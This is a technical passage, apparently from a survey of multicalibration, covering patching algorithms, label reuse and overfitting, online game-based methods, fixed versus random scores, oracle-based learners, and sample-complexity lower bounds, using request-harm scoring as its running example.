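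This is the same as training a classifier with different penalties for different mistakes. A group is a yes-or-no rule, and the best rule has the lowest total penalty when leaving out a harmful request adds 0.9 and including a harmless one adds 0.1. A second search with the signs of the residuals reversed finds groups whose scores are too high, so two searches per bin replace checking every group. An ERM (empirical risk minimization) oracle is a routine that solves such problems exactly, by finding the function in a class that fits weighted data best. Learning theorists call this agnostic learning because it does not assume that any rule in the class fits the data well.

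The loop can also work with a much less capable search routine. Kanade (2026), in *Agnostic Learning, Multicalibration, and Omniprediction*, defines a weak agnostic learner by a modest promise. If some rule in the class has a correlation of at least α with the residuals, the learner returns a function h, with values between −1 and 1, whose correlation is at least β. Here β can be much smaller than α, and h does not have to be one of the groups. The provider then moves every score a small step in the direction of h:

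new score = old score + β · h(X), cut off at 0 and 1

Each step lowers the Brier score by at least 2β · β − β² = β². The first term is the benefit of moving with the residuals, and the second is the most that overshooting can reduce that benefit. The procedure therefore takes at most 1/β² steps, or 10,000 if β is 0.01. Kanade proves this for multiaccuracy, where each step covers all scores at once. For multicalibration, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues apply the same idea within one bin at a time.

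Boosting builds an accurate predictor by adding up many weak rules, and patching is a form of boosting in which each rule is membership in a cell. The weaker requirements have their own versions of patching. For calibrated multiaccuracy, Kanade alternates between steps that make the scores multiaccurate and ordinary recalibration over all cases. Both lower the Brier score, and he rounds the scores finely enough that these reductions always exceed any increase from rounding.

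In *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026), the search routine can be almost any regression method, such as a decision tree or a linear model fitted to the residuals. Ye and Li show that the final scores are then calibrated for the functions the routine can fit in a single step and for combinations of these functions built up over all the steps. The choice of routine therefore determines what the scores are calibrated for, even if the provider never lists any groups.

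Agnostic learning is itself computationally hard. Kanade gives the example of linear classifiers, which correspond to groups defined by whether a weighted sum of features exceeds a threshold. Finding the linear classifier with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless a central conjecture of computer science is false. If the result may be some other kind of rule, the problem is not known to be NP-hard, but researchers still expect it to be intractable. The amount of data is not the obstacle, because the VC dimension, which measures how rich a class of yes-or-no functions is, is only d + 1 for linear classifiers with d features, or 51 for 50 features.

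A cleverer multicalibration algorithm could not avoid this difficulty. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any multicalibration method can be turned into a weak agnostic learner by training a multicalibrated predictor on the labels and answering "yes" whenever the score is above one half. If some group in the family correlates with the labels, so does this rule, except in a few easy cases where a constant answer works. A fast method for multicalibration would therefore give a fast method for weak agnostic learning. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the running time must in general grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups. To be practical for huge families, a method would need a running time that grows roughly with the logarithm of that number.

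Kanade shows that calibrated multiaccuracy is already enough to turn scores into good classifiers in this way, so settling for it does not help either. In practice, people use heuristics such as shallow trees and linear regressions, which are fast and often find large errors but can miss the worst group. If the loop stops because a heuristic found no large error, that is weaker evidence that none remains than if the loop had checked every cell.

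### Why reusing the same labels overfits

So far the loop has used true rates. In practice it can use only the rates observed in a labelled sample, and it selects the cells where these differ most from the scores. Suppose that 1,000 cells each contain 10 labelled requests, and that every cell has a true rate of 0.10 and a correct score of 0.10. A given cell has about a 7% chance of having three or more harmful requests among its ten, so about 70 cells will have an observed rate of 0.30 or more. The loop will patch the most extreme of these first. Each time it moves a score from 0.10 to 0.30, the Brier score on the sample falls by 0.04 times the cell's mass, and the Brier score on new requests rises by the same amount.

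If all the cells were known in advance, a large enough sample would solve the problem, since the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of cells. This is the case for multiaccuracy, where the groups to check never change. With multicalibration, the cells depend on the scores, and the scores depend on earlier patches that used the same labels. In the example with groups A and B, the cell "B at 0.15" exists only because the observed rate in A was 0.15, and a different sample might have given 0.17. Chance variation in the labels can affect both which cells the loop checks and the errors it measures in them, so the usual guarantee for a fixed list doesn't apply.

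The simplest remedy is to use fresh labels for every patch. A patch then can't fit chance patterns in the labels that led to it, but the labels run out quickly. If a provider has 10,000 labels and expects 40 patches, each patch gets 250 labels, and a cell with 5% of requests gets about 12 of those.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues found a way to reuse the labels by applying differential privacy, a standard for releasing statistics about people under which replacing one person's record barely changes the probability of any given release. Here, each labelled case is treated like a person's record. If no single label has much influence on the answers the loop receives, the loop cannot fit its corrections closely to chance patterns in the sample, so what it finds tends to hold for new cases too.

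The method applies this through an intermediary between the loop and the labels, called a guess-and-check oracle. For each cell, the loop submits its current average score as a guess. If the guess is close to the observed rate, the oracle only confirms it, and the loop moves on. If the guess is far off, the oracle returns an estimate of the rate with random noise added, and the loop makes a patch. Confirmations reveal very little about the labels, so the loop can receive many of them. The estimates are riskier because they reveal more, but each one leads to a patch, and the Brier score argument limits the number of patches. This approach needs fewer labels than using fresh samples, though still a large number.

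Roth shows that plain reuse is also safe if the sample is large enough, by counting every predictor that the loop could possibly produce. Each patch consists of a group, an old score and a new score. With |G| groups and 1/α possible scores, there are |G|/α² possible patches, and the loop makes at most 4/α² of them. The number of possible predictors is therefore at most

(|G|/α²)^(4/α² + 1)

With 100 groups and the loose tolerance α = 0.1, this comes to 10¹⁶⁰⁴ predictors. The number of labels needed grows with the natural logarithm of that count, which is about 3,700. If the sample is accurate for all of these predictors at once, it is accurate for whichever one the loop returns. Rounding therefore has a second purpose, because without a grid the list of possible predictors would not be finite.

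Most providers will have fewer labels than these guarantees demand, and Detommaso and colleagues propose practical measures for that situation. They combine them in a variant called iterative grouped linear binning, or IGLB:

- The cells are larger. Instead of the members of a group with one particular score, a cell contains all members with that score or lower, or all members with that score or higher. If a group has no error in any of these larger cells, it has none in any single bin, because a bin is the difference between two of them.
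- The patch can treat scores within a cell differently. It fits a straight line to the log-odds of the scores, so it can shift them all or pull extreme scores towards the middle. For example, halving the log-odds turns 0.9 into 0.75 and 0.1 into 0.25.
- The loop stops if the cell it has chosen is smaller than a set minimum.
- The provider keeps some labels aside, and the loop stops as soon as a patch fails to lower the Brier score on them.

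In experiments with language models, these changes removed much of IGHB's overfitting, but they may also make the loop stop before every group is within the tolerance. For example, the previous section described a group that made up 0.5% of requests and whose scores were all off by 0.50. Correcting it completely would lower the Brier score by only 0.005 × 0.25 = 0.00125. In a held-out set of 1,000 requests, only about five would belong to the group, so chance can easily hide such an improvement. A minimum cell size of 1% would rule out the patch altogether.

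Ye and Li use held-out labels to choose each correction. Their algorithm finds candidate corrections on one part of the data, uses the other part to measure which one addresses the largest error, and stops when that error is below the tolerance. They prove that, with enough data, the scores are multicalibrated when the loop stops for this reason. A stopping rule based on the held-out Brier score does not ensure this. They also describe a trade-off between calibration and accuracy on finite samples, where further corrections can keep reducing the measured calibration error while predictions for new cases get worse. Calibration and accuracy never conflict when the true rates are known. Because the held-out labels help choose every correction, the scores are gradually fitted to them too, so an independent check of the final scores requires labels that the loop has not used.

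These methods need so many labels mainly because they search for the worst cell afresh before every patch. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, in *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration*, describe patching as a game in which one player adjusts the scores and the other always responds with the worst cell. If the second player instead shifts its attention gradually from cell to cell, fewer labels are enough, but the resulting predictor chooses at random among the scores from different rounds.

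## Algorithms that need the fewest labelled examples

The patching loop and the methods that followed it each came with a proof that a certain number of labels is enough, but the proofs used different error measures. In April 2026, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* converted the main results to the summed error ε. The converted figures are sample complexities, meaning the number of labelled examples needed to reach a stated error with a stated probability, whatever the distribution of cases.

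The original loop needs about ε⁻⁷ labels. Two later methods need even more by this measure: one from the low-degree work of Gopalan, Kim and their co-authors, and the boosting method in *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2023). Methods that treat the problem as a game need far fewer. *Online Multivalid Learning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2022) reached ε⁻⁴, as did Haghtalab and colleagues. An algorithm from *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2025) leads to ε⁻³.

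| Method | Labels | At ε = 0.05 | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting for regression | ε⁻¹⁰ | 10 trillion | Fixed |
| Low-degree work, full version | ε⁻⁸ | 25.6 billion | Fixed |
| Original patching loop | ε⁻⁷ | 1.28 billion | Fixed |
| Games of 2022 and 2023 | ε⁻⁴ | 160,000 | Random |
| Algorithm of 2025 | ε⁻³ | 8,000 | Random |

The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors, and the number of groups matters only through its logarithm.

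Much of the spread in the exponents comes from converting each result to a bound on summed error. Haghtalab and colleagues' method needs about α⁻² labels to keep the bias of every cell below α. A summed error of ε takes about 1/ε bins with a bias of at most ε² each, so the method needs about ε⁻⁴ labels. The boosting method needs about ρ⁻⁵ labels for a squared error of ρ. The summed error can be as large as the square root of ρ, so guaranteeing a summed error of ε requires setting ρ to ε², which doubles the exponent to 10. The original loop's exponent falls from 7 to 5.5 if every group makes up at least some fixed share of cases. All these figures are upper bounds from proofs, so a method may need fewer labels on real data than its row lists.

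### Using each label once, in a stream

The patching loop risks overfitting because it keeps reusing the same labels. The ε⁻³ method goes through the labelled requests one at a time. It scores each request before using its label, then uses the label to adjust how it scores the next one.

The adjustments come from a game in which one player chooses scores and the other looks for errors in them. Scores lie on a grid with steps of 1/K, so there are about K of them. The multicalibration error adds up absolute biases, and a sum of absolute values equals the largest total obtainable by choosing a plus or minus sign for each term. The second player therefore uses tests that each consist of a group g and a sign σ(v) for every score v. A plus means the score is too high for the group, and a minus means it is too low. If a request in the group gets score v and has outcome y, the test's gain is σ(v)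 · (v − y), and the gain is zero for requests outside the group. The average gain of the best test equals the multicalibration error on the stream.

In the version that Noarov and Roth describe, the game runs as follows:

1. Give every test the same weight.
2. Take the next request. For each score v, add up the weighted signs σ(v) of all tests whose group contains the request, and call the total c(v).
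3. Choose a score, or a random mixture of scores, for which the weighted tests gain almost nothing on average, whether or not the request is harmful.
4. Look at the label. Increase the weight of the tests that gained and reduce the weight of those that lost.
5. Return to step 2 until the labels run out.

Step 3 often requires a random choice. Suppose that c(0.50) = −0.2 and c(0.55) = 0.2, so most of the weight is on tests for which 0.50 is too low and 0.55 too high. If the method chooses 0.50 and the request is harmful, the weighted tests gain −0.2 × (0.50 − 1) = 0.10. If it chooses 0.55 and the request is harmless, they gain 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11. But if it picks one of the two scores with equal probability, the average gain is only 0.005, whether or not the request is harmful.

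A suitable choice always exists. If c(0) is positive or zero, a score of 0 is safe, and if c(1) is negative or zero, a score of 1 is safe. Otherwise c changes from negative to positive between two neighbouring scores, and the method can mix those two. The remaining average gain comes from the distance between them and is at most 1/(2K).

The weighted tests therefore gain almost nothing over the whole stream. The single best test could still gain more, but the rule for updating the weights limits the difference. With M tests and T requests, the best test gains at most about √(ln M / T) more per request than the weighted tests do. If |G| is the number of groups, there are about |G| · 2ᴷ tests, and the logarithm of this number is roughly K + ln |G|. Ignoring constants, the error on the stream is at most

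1/K + √((K + ln |G|)/T)

This bound covers the requests in the stream, but the provider needs to score new ones. To score a new request, the final predictor picks one of the T rounds at random and applies that round's scoring rule. Each rule depended only on earlier requests, so the next labelled request could test it on data that had not been used to choose it. The differences between these test results and the true errors mostly average out, leaving another term of the same size as the square root above. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* uses this conversion, known as online-to-batch, to turn the 2025 algorithm into a predictor for new cases.

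A finer grid (larger K) reduces rounding error but allows more ways for the scores to be wrong. When the number of groups is moderate, the error is about 1/K + √(K/T), and setting K = T^(1/3) makes both terms equal to T^(−1/3). Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about ε⁻³ labels, and halving the error takes eight times as many.

With 8,000 labels and K = 20, each term is 0.05, so the total is 0.10. Reducing the total to 0.05 under this simplified formula takes 54,000 labels and K = 60, and the real constants and logarithms would change the number of labels further. The 8,000 in the table is useful for comparing methods, but it is not an estimate of how many labels to collect.

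The 2025 algorithm improves on the earlier games because it accounts for how many requests each cell receives. The earlier proofs bounded the bias of every cell by about 1/√T, so the total over K cells could reach K/√T. But a cell with n requests has a bias of only about √n/T, and over K cells that share T requests, these biases add up to at most √(K/T). With 8,000 labels and 20 scores, the earlier bound is 0.22 and the newer one is 0.05. The next section explains why no method can do better than about ε⁻³ labels in general.

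The game is also practical if the provider can list the groups. With 100 groups and 20 scores there are about 105 million tests, but Noarov and Roth show that the method can compute every test's weight from 2,000 running totals, one for each combination of group and score.

### From random scores to fixed ones

This predictor can give the same request different scores each time it is sent. Suppose a provider blocks every request with a score above 0.52, and a certain request scores 0.50 half the time and 0.55 the other half. A user who sends it ten times will almost certainly have it accepted at least once. Noarov and Roth add that random scores make a predictor harder to audit and its results harder to reproduce, and that two identical people can receive different predictions. Randomness matters much less for a forecast of next month's total, because the random differences in scores average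 out over many requests.

Haghtalab and colleagues had already obtained fixed scores from a game like patching, in which the second player always responds with the worst cell. If the worst error were large in every round, the first player's total loss would exceed what its learning rule allows. So the scores from at least one round must be good on their own, and a few extra labels are enough to find that round. But this version needs more labels, about ε⁻⁶ according to Noarov and Roth, or 64 million at ε = 0.05.

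A simpler idea is to run the random predictor once for each possible input and keep the result. This works if no single input makes up much of the traffic, because the effects of many small random choices cancel out. It can fail if inputs repeat, as they do when many users send the same prompt or when the predictor uses only a few coarse features.

Noarov and Roth illustrate the failure with a population of two inputs. Suppose half of all requests are one prompt, which is never harmful, and half are another, which always is. A random predictor gives the harmless prompt a score of 1/3 two times out of three and a score of 2/3 otherwise. It does the reverse for the harmful prompt. One third of the cases that score 1/3 are harmful, and two thirds of those that score 2/3 are, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. If the provider instead fixes one of these scores for each prompt, the error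 is at least 1/6. The error is 1/6 when both prompts get the same score, because half the cases with that score are harmful. Using each prompt's average score, 4/9 for the harmless prompt and 5/9 for the harmful one, gives a larger error of 4/9.

In this example the provider could estimate each prompt's rate of harm from its labels. Doing this only for common prompts and fixing random scores for the rest would not work in general, because many prompts are too rare for direct estimation and too common for random scores. With ε = 0.05 and 8,000 labels, estimating a prompt's rate to within about 0.05 takes around 400 labels for that prompt, so it must make up at least 5% of traffic. Fixing a random score is safe only if the prompt makes up less than about ε³ of traffic, or one request in 8,000. Estimating the rates of all prompts above that limit would take about ε⁻⁵ labels, which is 3.2 million.

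In June 2026, Noarov and Roth solved the problem by using whatever the labels show about each prompt, even if it is not enough for a precise estimate. Their method divides the labels into three parts:

1. The first part provides a confidence interval for each prompt's rate of harm. The interval is narrow for a prompt that appears often and runs from 0 to 1 for a prompt that appears once or never.
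2. The second part is the stream for the game. For each prompt, the game may use only scores in or near its interval. As long as the interval contains the true rate, this restriction does not weaken the guarantee.
3. The third part divides the prompts that did not appear in the first part into a finite number of pieces. The method sorts the prompts in this part, for example alphabetically, and uses them as the boundaries between pieces.

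The method then makes one random draw for each piece and one for each prompt from the first part. It stores these draws permanently, and they determine every later score.

The intervals limit how much error the fixed draws can add. With N labels, a prompt that makes up a share p of traffic appears about Np times, so its interval has a width of about 1/√(Np). Fixing its score can change a test's result by about p/√(Np) = √(p/N). The draws for different prompts are independent, so the squares of these effects add up, and the sum of p/N over all prompts is at most 1/N. Prompts that never appeared contribute a similar amount. For all tests at once, the extra error is therefore about √((K + ln |G|)/N), the same as the error of the game itself. In the example with two prompts, the intervals narrow around 0 and 1, which rules out scores of 1/3 and 2/3.

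The method needs about

ε⁻³ + ε⁻² · log |G|

labels, up to further logarithmic factors. This matches the best rate for random scores and improves on the bound in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, which multiplies ε⁻³ by log |G|. For the 3.7 million conjunctions of four attributes at ε = 0.05, adding the terms gives about 14,000 labels, while multiplying them gives about 121,000.

A prompt now gets the same score every time, although the score still depends partly on a random draw made during training. Noarov and Roth also show how to remove this randomness by trying a limited set of draws and using additional labels to choose one.

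### When the groups are too many to list

The running time of this method grows with the number of groups, because it keeps running totals for each one. The linear classifiers with 50 features in the previous section have a VC dimension d of only 51, but there are infinitely many of them. Noarov and Roth can handle such a class if given a finite list in which every group has a close match. The number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so about ε⁻³ + dε⁻² labels are enough. But the list can have on the order of (1/ε)ᵈ entries, which is more than 10⁶⁶ for d = 51 and ε = 0.05, so no computer could go through it.

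In October 2026, Okoroafor presented an algorithm that uses an ERM oracle, a routine that finds the group that best fits weighted data. It needs about d/ε³ labels and a number of oracle calls polynomial in d and 1/ε. The best earlier methods of this kind needed about 1/ε⁷ labels. The algorithm uses a similar game but has to solve two problems that don't arise when the groups are given as a list.

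The algorithm must choose good tests without keeping a weight for every group. This is easier here because the requests are independent random draws. If they could arrive in the worst possible order, an oracle would not be enough to do this quickly. In each round, the algorithm adds random noise to the record of earlier errors and uses the oracle to find the group that best fits the noisy record. The noise prevents a single new example from changing the choice too much. Buzaglo and Hazan analysed this technique earlier in 2026, and Okoroafor strengthened their guarantee so that it holds for many learners at once.

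The other problem is the number of sign patterns. With about K scores there are about 2ᴷ patterns, and each would need a learner of its own. Okoroafor replaces them with fewer than 4(K + 1) patterns from a Hadamard matrix, a table of plus and minus signs in which any two columns agree in exactly half the rows. For four scores, the patterns are these and their opposites:

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 |
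|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | + | + | + | + |
| Pattern 2 | + | − | + | − |
| Pattern 3 | + | + | − | − |
| Pattern 4 | + | − | − | + |

Suppose a group's biases at the four scores are 0.01, −0.01, −0.01 and −0.01. The summed error is 0.04, but no pattern in the table matches all four signs. Each pattern gives a total of 0.02 or −0.02, so the patterns detect half the error. With m scores, some pattern always detects at least a fraction 1/√m of the summed error. Okoroafor proves that no other fixed set of polynomially many patterns does much better.

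This loss explains the d/ε³ label requirement. With T labels, each learner has an error of about √(d/T), and compensating for the undetected part multiplies that error by about √K. The total error is about 1/K + √(Kd/T), and with K close to 1/ε, reducing it to ε takes d/ε³ labels. With a list of groups, K and d are added under the square root instead of multiplied.

If the algorithm measured errors at the scores it draws, the rounding error would also be multiplied by √K, and the number of labelled examples required would rise to ε⁻⁴. Okoroafor avoids this by measuring errors at the average of the two neighbouring scores. In the earlier example, the average of 0.50 and 0.55 is 0.525, where the weighted tests gain exactly zero. The algorithm then accounts for the rounding only once, at the end. It can also produce fixed scores, using Noarov and Roth's construction.

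For the class with d = 51 and ε = 0.05, the formula d/ε³ gives 408,000 labels, compared with 28,400 for the method that needs an impossibly long list. The number of oracle calls is about d/ε⁶, or more than 3 billion, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The guarantee also requires the oracle to find the best group almost exactly at every call, so it would not hold for a provider that used a heuristic instead.

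### What the oracle costs in labels

Okoroafor also proves that a learner needs the larger number of labels, d/ε³ up to logarithmic factors, if it knows the class only through the oracle and makes polynomially many calls. This is true even if its other computations are unlimited. The result holds when d is at least 1/ε, up to a logarithmic factor, and at most some fixed power of 1/ε.

The difference is large for rich classes. If d = ε⁻², a learner with an oracle needs about ε⁻⁵ labels, while about ε⁻⁴ are enough with a list of groups. At ε = 0.05, d is 400, and the two formulas give 3.2 million and 160,000 labels.

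The proof uses a class of groups for which the oracle's answers don't help the learner. The inputs are divided into about 1/ε blocks of about d inputs each. Each input's true rate is slightly above or below the centre of its block, by an amount proportional to ε, and the learner isn't given the direction. A few groups in the class would reveal this pattern, but the class also contains a huge number of random groups. For any weights the learner could choose without information about the pattern, one of the random groups fits at least as well as the revealing ones, so the oracle can always return that random group. The learner must therefore find the pattern from labels alone. Determining whether one input's rate is above or below the centre takes about 1/ε² labels, and there are about d/ε inputs, so the learner needs about d/ε³ labels in total.

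The theorem applies only to learners that access the class of groups through an oracle. A learner given a description of the class could see which groups reveal the pattern, so the theorem does not show that a known family, such as small decision trees, needs this many labels. A learner can also use fewer labels by making far more oracle calls. If it checks every sign pattern, about ε⁻³ + dε⁻² labels are enough, but with K = 20 it makes about 2 million calls per label. When d is well below 1/ε, the two rates differ by at most a factor of d, and nobody knows which is correct. The constants are also unspecified, so the theorem does not settle whether the 408,000 labels for d = 51 could be reduced.

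### The rate for swap multicalibration

Swap multicalibration allows the worst group to differ from bin to bin, and Okoroafor shows that this makes it more expensive. In labels, without constants and logarithms, the best known methods need:

| | With a list of groups | With an ERM oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Multicalibration | ε⁻³ + dε⁻² | dε⁻³ |
| Swap multicalibration | dε⁻³ | dε⁻⁴ |

With a list, multicalibration needs one group that exposes errors across all the bins, while swap multicalibration involves a separate search in each of about 1/ε bins. The dimension d is therefore multiplied by about 1/ε. For a finite family, the rate is ε⁻³ · log |G|, so the 3.7 million conjunctions would again take about 121,000 labels at ε = 0.05, compared with 14,000 for ordinary multicalibration.

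The rate of dε⁻³ is the best possible for swap multicalibration, even with unlimited computation. The proof again uses blocks of inputs, but now half the inputs in each block have rates slightly above the centre and half slightly below. A predictor that gives every input the centre of its block has a tiny multicalibration error without using any labels, because a single group can reveal the differences in only one block. The swap error adds up the errors of the worst group in each block, so to keep it small the learner must find out which inputs are above the centre in nearly every block.

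With an oracle, the algorithm runs a separate learner for each score. Each learner's error bound grows with the total number of rounds, even though its score comes up in only some of them. Adding up about 1/ε such bounds produces the extra factor of 1/ε. Running each learner only on the rounds that involve its score would not help, because those requests would no longer be independent random draws. Okoroafor knows of no method with polynomially many oracle calls that avoids the extra factor.

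## Why fewer examples cannot suffice, and what weaker requirements save

To reach a multicalibration error of ε on a provider's list of groups, the best algorithms need about ε⁻³ labels, plus a smaller term that depends on the number of groups. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that no algorithm can do better in general, even with unlimited computing time and random scores. Previously, the only known lower bound that covered random scores was ε⁻², the number of labels needed to estimate a single rate.

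That label requirement follows from ordinary sampling error. An observed rate based on n labels is typically off by up to 0.5/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many labels. Overall calibration needs no more labels than this, because a provider can estimate the base rate and assign it to every case. Multicalibration needs more only if the groups rule out such coarse scores. The proof therefore constructs a population and a family of groups for which a predictor can satisfy multicalibration only by predicting close to the true rates for about 1/ε different kinds of case.

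### A staircase of rates that hides a codeword

The population contains m equally common kinds of case, numbered from 1 to m and arranged in pairs. The learner knows the rate of the first kind in each pair. The second kind has either the same rate or a slightly higher one, and the learner does not know which. Call this small rise γ. The known rate goes up by 4γ from each pair to the next, so the true rates climb like a staircase. If the construction uses rates between 1/4 and 3/4, γ is 1/(16m). With 16 kinds, the rates are:

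| Pair | First kind | Second kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 or 0.2539 |
| 2 | 0.2656 | 0.2656 or 0.2695 |
| 3 | 0.2813 | 0.2813 or 0.2852 |
| … | … | … |
| 8 | 0.3594 | 0.3594 or 0.3633 |

Writing 1 for a rise and 0 for no rise gives a string of m/2 bits. The proof uses only strings from a code, a set of strings (codewords) chosen so that any two differ in at least an eighth of their places. A learner that gets only a few bits wrong can therefore still identify the codeword. Even with this restriction, the number of codewords grows exponentially with m.

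### A few groups that imitate every threshold

Suppose a predictor gives the same score v to several kinds of case. This overestimates the rates that are below v and underestimates those above it. Because the rates increase from one kind to the next, all the overestimates come before the underestimates. An auditor can therefore add up the errors without cancellation by using a threshold, which is a set of weights equal to +1 up to some kind and −1 after it.

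Each score may need a different threshold, so if the groups were "all kinds up to number r", one for each r, every bin could be wrong for a different group. Swap multicalibration would detect these errors, but the ordinary multicalibration error could be up to m times smaller than their total.

The construction solves this with a small set of groups that combine to give every threshold:

1. Split the kinds below the threshold into blocks whose lengths are different powers of two. For example, the first 11 kinds form a block of 8, a block of 2 and a block of 1.
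2. For each block length, give every block a signature, which is a long string of pluses and minuses. Choose the signatures so that any two are nearly uncorrelated.
3. For each place in the signatures, define one group of all kinds whose block has a plus there and another of all kinds whose block has a minus.

An auditor picks out one block by combining these groups, using the block's own signature as weights. The result is 1 on that block and close to 0 on every other block of the same length. Adding up the blocks from step 1 gives the threshold, with an error of at most 1/4 in each kind's weight. The number of groups grows like (log m)⁴, which is far smaller than m when m is large.

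### From a low error to a count of labels

The argument has three steps. It starts by showing that a low multicalibration error forces a low prediction error, which is the average distance between a case's score and its true rate. For each score, the exact threshold would add up the absolute errors in that bin. The imitation is off by at most 1/4, so it captures at least three quarters of them. It is also a combination of groups, and the same groups serve every score. The sizes of their weights add up to at most 1 + 4 log₂ m, so the total over all bins cannot exceed the multicalibration error by more than that factor. After rounding up the constants,

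prediction error ≤ 6(1 + log₂ m) × multicalibration error

Next, a low prediction error is enough to identify the codeword. The staircases of two codewords differ by γ for at least m/16 kinds, so their average distance is at least γ/16. If the prediction error is at most γ/64, the scores are within γ/64 of the true staircase and at least 3γ/64 from every other one. Comparing the scores with each possible staircase therefore identifies the codeword. If the scores are random, the comparison uses the average score for each kind. Since γ is proportional to 1/m, this works when the multicalibration error is somewhat smaller than 1/m. For a target error of ε, the proof can thus take m to be 1/ε, up to a logarithmic factor.

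Finally, Fano's inequality gives the number of labels needed. It implies that reliably identifying one of N equally likely possibilities requires a substantial part of log N units of information. Here log N is proportional to m, because the number of codewords is exponential in m. A single label provides at most about γ² units, or 1/m², because the possible rates for any kind differ by at most γ. The learner therefore needs about m × m² = m³ labels.

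A less formal argument gives the same count. Distinguishing a kind's rate from one that is higher by γ takes about 1/γ² labels of that kind, which is proportional to m². Only one label in m belongs to any given kind, so the learner needs about m × m² labels in total. With m close to 1/ε, this is about ε⁻³. For example, 20 kinds that each take 400 labels require 8,000 labels. The exact theorem is weaker by a factor of log³(1/ε).

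### Why a fixed number of groups is cheaper

The proof works only if the number of groups grows as ε shrinks. If a provider has a fixed number of groups |G|, each case has one of at most 2^|G| membership patterns, such as "in Spanish, through the API, not from a new account". The provider can estimate the rate for each pattern and use it as the score. With n labels, the estimate for a pattern that makes up a share p of cases is off by about 1/√(np), which adds √(p/n) to the summed error. Over 2^|G| patterns, these contributions sum to at most √(2^|G|/n), so about 2^|G|/ε² labels are enough.

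At ε = 0.05, this gives 3,200 labels for three groups and 6,400 for four. Five groups require 12,800, more than the 8,000 from ε⁻³, and ten require about 410,000. But far fewer than 2^|G| patterns may occur in the data. Ten language groups that never overlap produce at most 11 patterns, including "none of these", so about 4,400 labels would be enough.

The threshold between the two rates therefore lies somewhere in the growth of |G|. For any constant number of groups the rate is ε⁻², and (log 1/ε)⁴ groups are enough to force ε⁻³, apart from logarithmic factors. For families larger than some power of log(1/ε), Lu and colleagues give the joint rate as

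log |G|/ε² + 1/ε³

The algorithm of Noarov and Roth reaches this rate, so the exact rate remains unknown only for some smaller families of groups. Estimating every pattern takes fewer than ε⁻³ examples only when there are fewer than about log₂(1/ε) groups, and the unknown range lies between that number and the size at which the lower bound applies. If we ignore constants, at ε = 0.05 this range is from about 4 groups to about 80.

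### What a worst-case bound leaves open

Sample complexity describes the worst case, so the lower bound means only that with substantially fewer labels, any learner will fail on some staircase more than a third of the time. A real provider's traffic may be much easier. If groups such as languages and customers don't combine into thresholds, one score can cover many kinds of request and still pass. The learner in the theorem also has only the labels and the groups to start with, whereas a provider may already have good scores from a model trained on other data.

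If only 2% of requests are harmful, scoring every request 0 gives a multicalibration error of at most 0.02, which meets a tolerance of 0.05 without any labels. A useful tolerance would therefore have to be well below 0.02. At ε = 0.002 the formula gives 125 million labels, but the staircase used here has rates of 1/4 and above, so the proof does not show that a population with rare harm needs that many.

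The theorem shows that, in the worst case, halving a small enough error takes about eight times as many labels. However, its constants are too loose to set a minimum at ordinary tolerances. The smallest staircase in the construction has 16 kinds, and even there the proof can recover the codeword only if the multicalibration error is below about 0.000002. The construction would also list about 248,000 groups for those 16 kinds, which have only 65,536 subsets. The 8,000 labels at ε = 0.05 are therefore not a proven minimum.

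### The price of a requirement depends on its tests

A provider that cannot afford ε⁻³ labels can ask for less. To compare the options, it helps to write each requirement as a list of tests. A test gives every case a weight, which may depend on its features and its score, and the predictor passes if the weighted errors average to nearly zero. Noarov and Roth prove that a learner can satisfy any finite list of tests, with fixed scores, using about

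log(number of tests)/ε²

labels. Multiaccuracy has one test for each group, so it costs about log |G|/ε². Degree-k multicalibration has k tests for each group, one for each power of the score, so the same theorem gives log(k|G|)/ε². This improves on the ε⁻⁴ log |G| that the original low-degree work needed, according to the conversions in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*.

For full multicalibration, the roughly 2^(1/ε) patterns of signs over the scores produce the ε⁻³ term.

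Counting tests gives an upper bound on the number of labeled examples needed, but some requirements need fewer. Overall calibration also involves 2^(1/ε) sign patterns, yet giving everyone the same score satisfies it with ε⁻² examples. For multiaccuracy, the upper bound is tight. Lu and colleagues describe a population with about log |G| kinds of case, each with a rate slightly above or below a known value. The groups are varied enough that accurate averages in all of them reveal whether the rate is above or below that value for most kinds of case. Determining this takes about 1/ε² labels for each kind, so the total is log |G|/ε².

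The table gives the number of examples needed for the family of 3.7 million conjunctions, ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors. For omniprediction, it assumes an equally large class of auditors.

| Requirement | Labels | At ε = 0.05 | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall calibration | ε⁻² | 400 | 10,000 |
| Multiaccuracy | log \|G\| · ε⁻² | 6,000 | 151,000 |
| Degree-3 multicalibration | log(3\|G\|) · ε⁻² | 6,500 | 162,000 |
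| Omniprediction | (log \|C\| + log(1/ε)) · ε⁻² | 7,200 | 197,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, random scores | log \|G\| · ε⁻² + ε^(−5/2) | 7,800 | 251,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed scores | log \|G\| · ε⁻² + (log \|G\|)^(1/3) · ε^(−8/3) | 13,300 | 684,000 |
| Multicalibration | log \|G\| · ε⁻² + ε⁻³ | 14,000 | 1,150,000 |

At ε = 0.05, the number of groups accounts for much of the number of examples needed, so weaker requirements reduce that number by at most about half, unless the provider drops the group requirement altogether. The reduction is larger at ε = 0.01. The same ε is stricter in some rows than in others.

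### Calibrated multiaccuracy: random scores are cheaper

Until November 2026, nobody had shown that calibrated multiaccuracy needs fewer labels than multicalibration. Lu and colleagues then determined how many labels it needs, up to logarithmic factors, for both random and fixed scores.

Their method for random scores first learns a detailed score and then rounds it at random to one of the two neighbouring values on a grid. For example, if the grid contains 0.50 and 0.60, a score of 0.52 becomes 0.60 one time in five and 0.50 otherwise. The average is still 0.52, so rounding does not change any group's average score.

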